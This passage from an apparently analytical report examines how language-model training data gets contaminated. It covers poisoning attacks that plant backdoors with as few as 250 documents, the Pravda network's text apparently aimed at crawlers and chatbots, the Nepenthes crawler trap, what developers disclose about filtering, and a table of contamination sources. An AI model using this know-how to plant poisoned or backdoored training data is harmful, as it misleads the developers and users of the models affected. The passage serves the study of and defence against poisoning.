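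How much the correction matters depends on whether an attack needs a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of documents. The lower figure is less than a tenth of the 0.1% that Zhang and colleagues used in their main experiments, but nine times the share at which their gibberish attack worked. It amounts to about 280 million tokens, more than 600 times as much text as in the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues planted. Altering 6.5% of Wikipedia would mean changing about 400,000 articles, which would probably attract attention, but an attacker who needed only 250 documents would have to change far fewer.

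### Text published for models to find

Carlini and colleagues wrote that they knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset. Since then, people have published text that seems intended for models.

The best-known case is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims in dozens of languages. In early 2025, the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit that studies disinformation, argued that the sites' real audience might be web crawlers and language models, because the sites were so hard for people to use. It estimated that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. If an average-sized Common Crawl snapshot included a full year's articles, they would make up about 0.2% of its usable pages, although many are copies or translations that a developer's filters might remove.

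NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots in March 2025 and reported that they repeated false claims from the network about a third of the time. Later that year, Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots with different questions and found that 5% of answers repeated such claims and 8% referred to the network's sites. They concluded that the chatbots did this mainly when they could find few better sources.

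Neither test shows that the models had absorbed the claims in training. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, and one that links to a recent article has most likely retrieved it. In the formal game, a retrieved page is more like part of a prompt than an example. It can affect an answer even if it is the only page of its kind, but only while the search engine returns it. Planted training text has to survive crawling, filtering and later training, but then it can affect answers even when the chatbot isn't searching. Researchers can separate the effects of retrieval and training by asking the same questions with search turned off.

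Other people have openly tried to spoil training data. Nepenthes, a program that an anonymous developer released in January 2025, traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages and can fill those pages with nonsense. But nonsense is one of the easier kinds of planted text to filter out.

### What developers disclose

Soldaini and colleagues observed in 2024 that developers of the leading commercial models revealed almost nothing about their training data. The companies' later documents tend to name categories of data without giving amounts. Anthropic's 2025 system card for its Claude 4 models, for example, lists public web pages, data from contractors and consenting users, and synthetic text that the company generated. It mentions filtering but doesn't give the amount of each kind of data that remained.

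Open projects give more detail. For Dolma's web pages, Soldaini and colleagues first removed non-English text and very frequent paragraphs, which eliminated 84% of the raw data. They then removed text that broke rules about form, such as paragraphs that don't end in punctuation, and used classifiers to remove hateful and sexual material. None of these steps checks whether a statement is true, so a false statement can pass all of them.

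Some developers try to avoid machine-written web text by filtering pages by date. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* dropped every page that Common Crawl had collected in 2023 or later. It then added synthetic text from a public collection with about 338 million rewritten documents in each of four styles. The aim was evidently to control which machine-written text the models received.

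Two recent papers also describe adding synthetic text. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the Korean company SK Telecom, lists synthetic data, some of it generated by other developers' open models, among the sources of the model's 8.2 trillion training tokens. The developers also updated the English web data to more recent snapshots, which probably brought in more machine-written pages. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), on open models for Portuguese, describes a synthetic dataset that three Qwen models wrote from 15 existing datasets. A model had already written one of the 15, Cosmopedia, so part of the new text is two steps removed from human writing. The developers filtered the results for quality and removed passages that overlapped with test questions.

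### The regime that fits each source

| Source of contamination | Closest regime | How certain |
|---|---|---|
| Honest human errors | Constant noise rate | Likely, but the rate is unknown |
| Model-written web pages | Constant or growing noise rate, if models keep making new errors | The growth in pages is well established, the number of false ones is not |
| A single planting campaign | Fixed number of false examples | Fairly certain |
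| Campaigns that never stop | Vanishing or constant noise rate, depending on how fast the rest of the data grows | Very uncertain |
| Synthetic text that developers add | Constant share, chosen by the developer | The practice is certain, its error rate is rarely public |

These are judgements about trends, not measurements. The noise rate from honest errors would fall to zero only if developers kept improving their filters forever, and Dolma's filters don't check facts.

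For model-written pages, the formal noise rate would be their share of everything collected so far, not just of the latest snapshot. If a developer pooled equal amounts of text from every month since January 2019, the estimates by Visokay and colleagues imply that models would have written or helped write about 6% of the pages, compared with 24% in August 2026 alone. The pooled share is still rising. A cut-off at the end of 2022 would stop the rise but also exclude everything people have written since.

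A single campaign's share of the data shrinks as the dataset grows, although Souly and colleagues found that the smaller share did little to weaken some backdoors. A network that publishes millions of articles a year could keep its share steady if its output grew as fast as the web.

Replay is the hardest source to measure. The detectors in these surveys estimate whether a model wrote a page, but not which model, so their results don't show how much of a developer's new training data came from its own earlier models.
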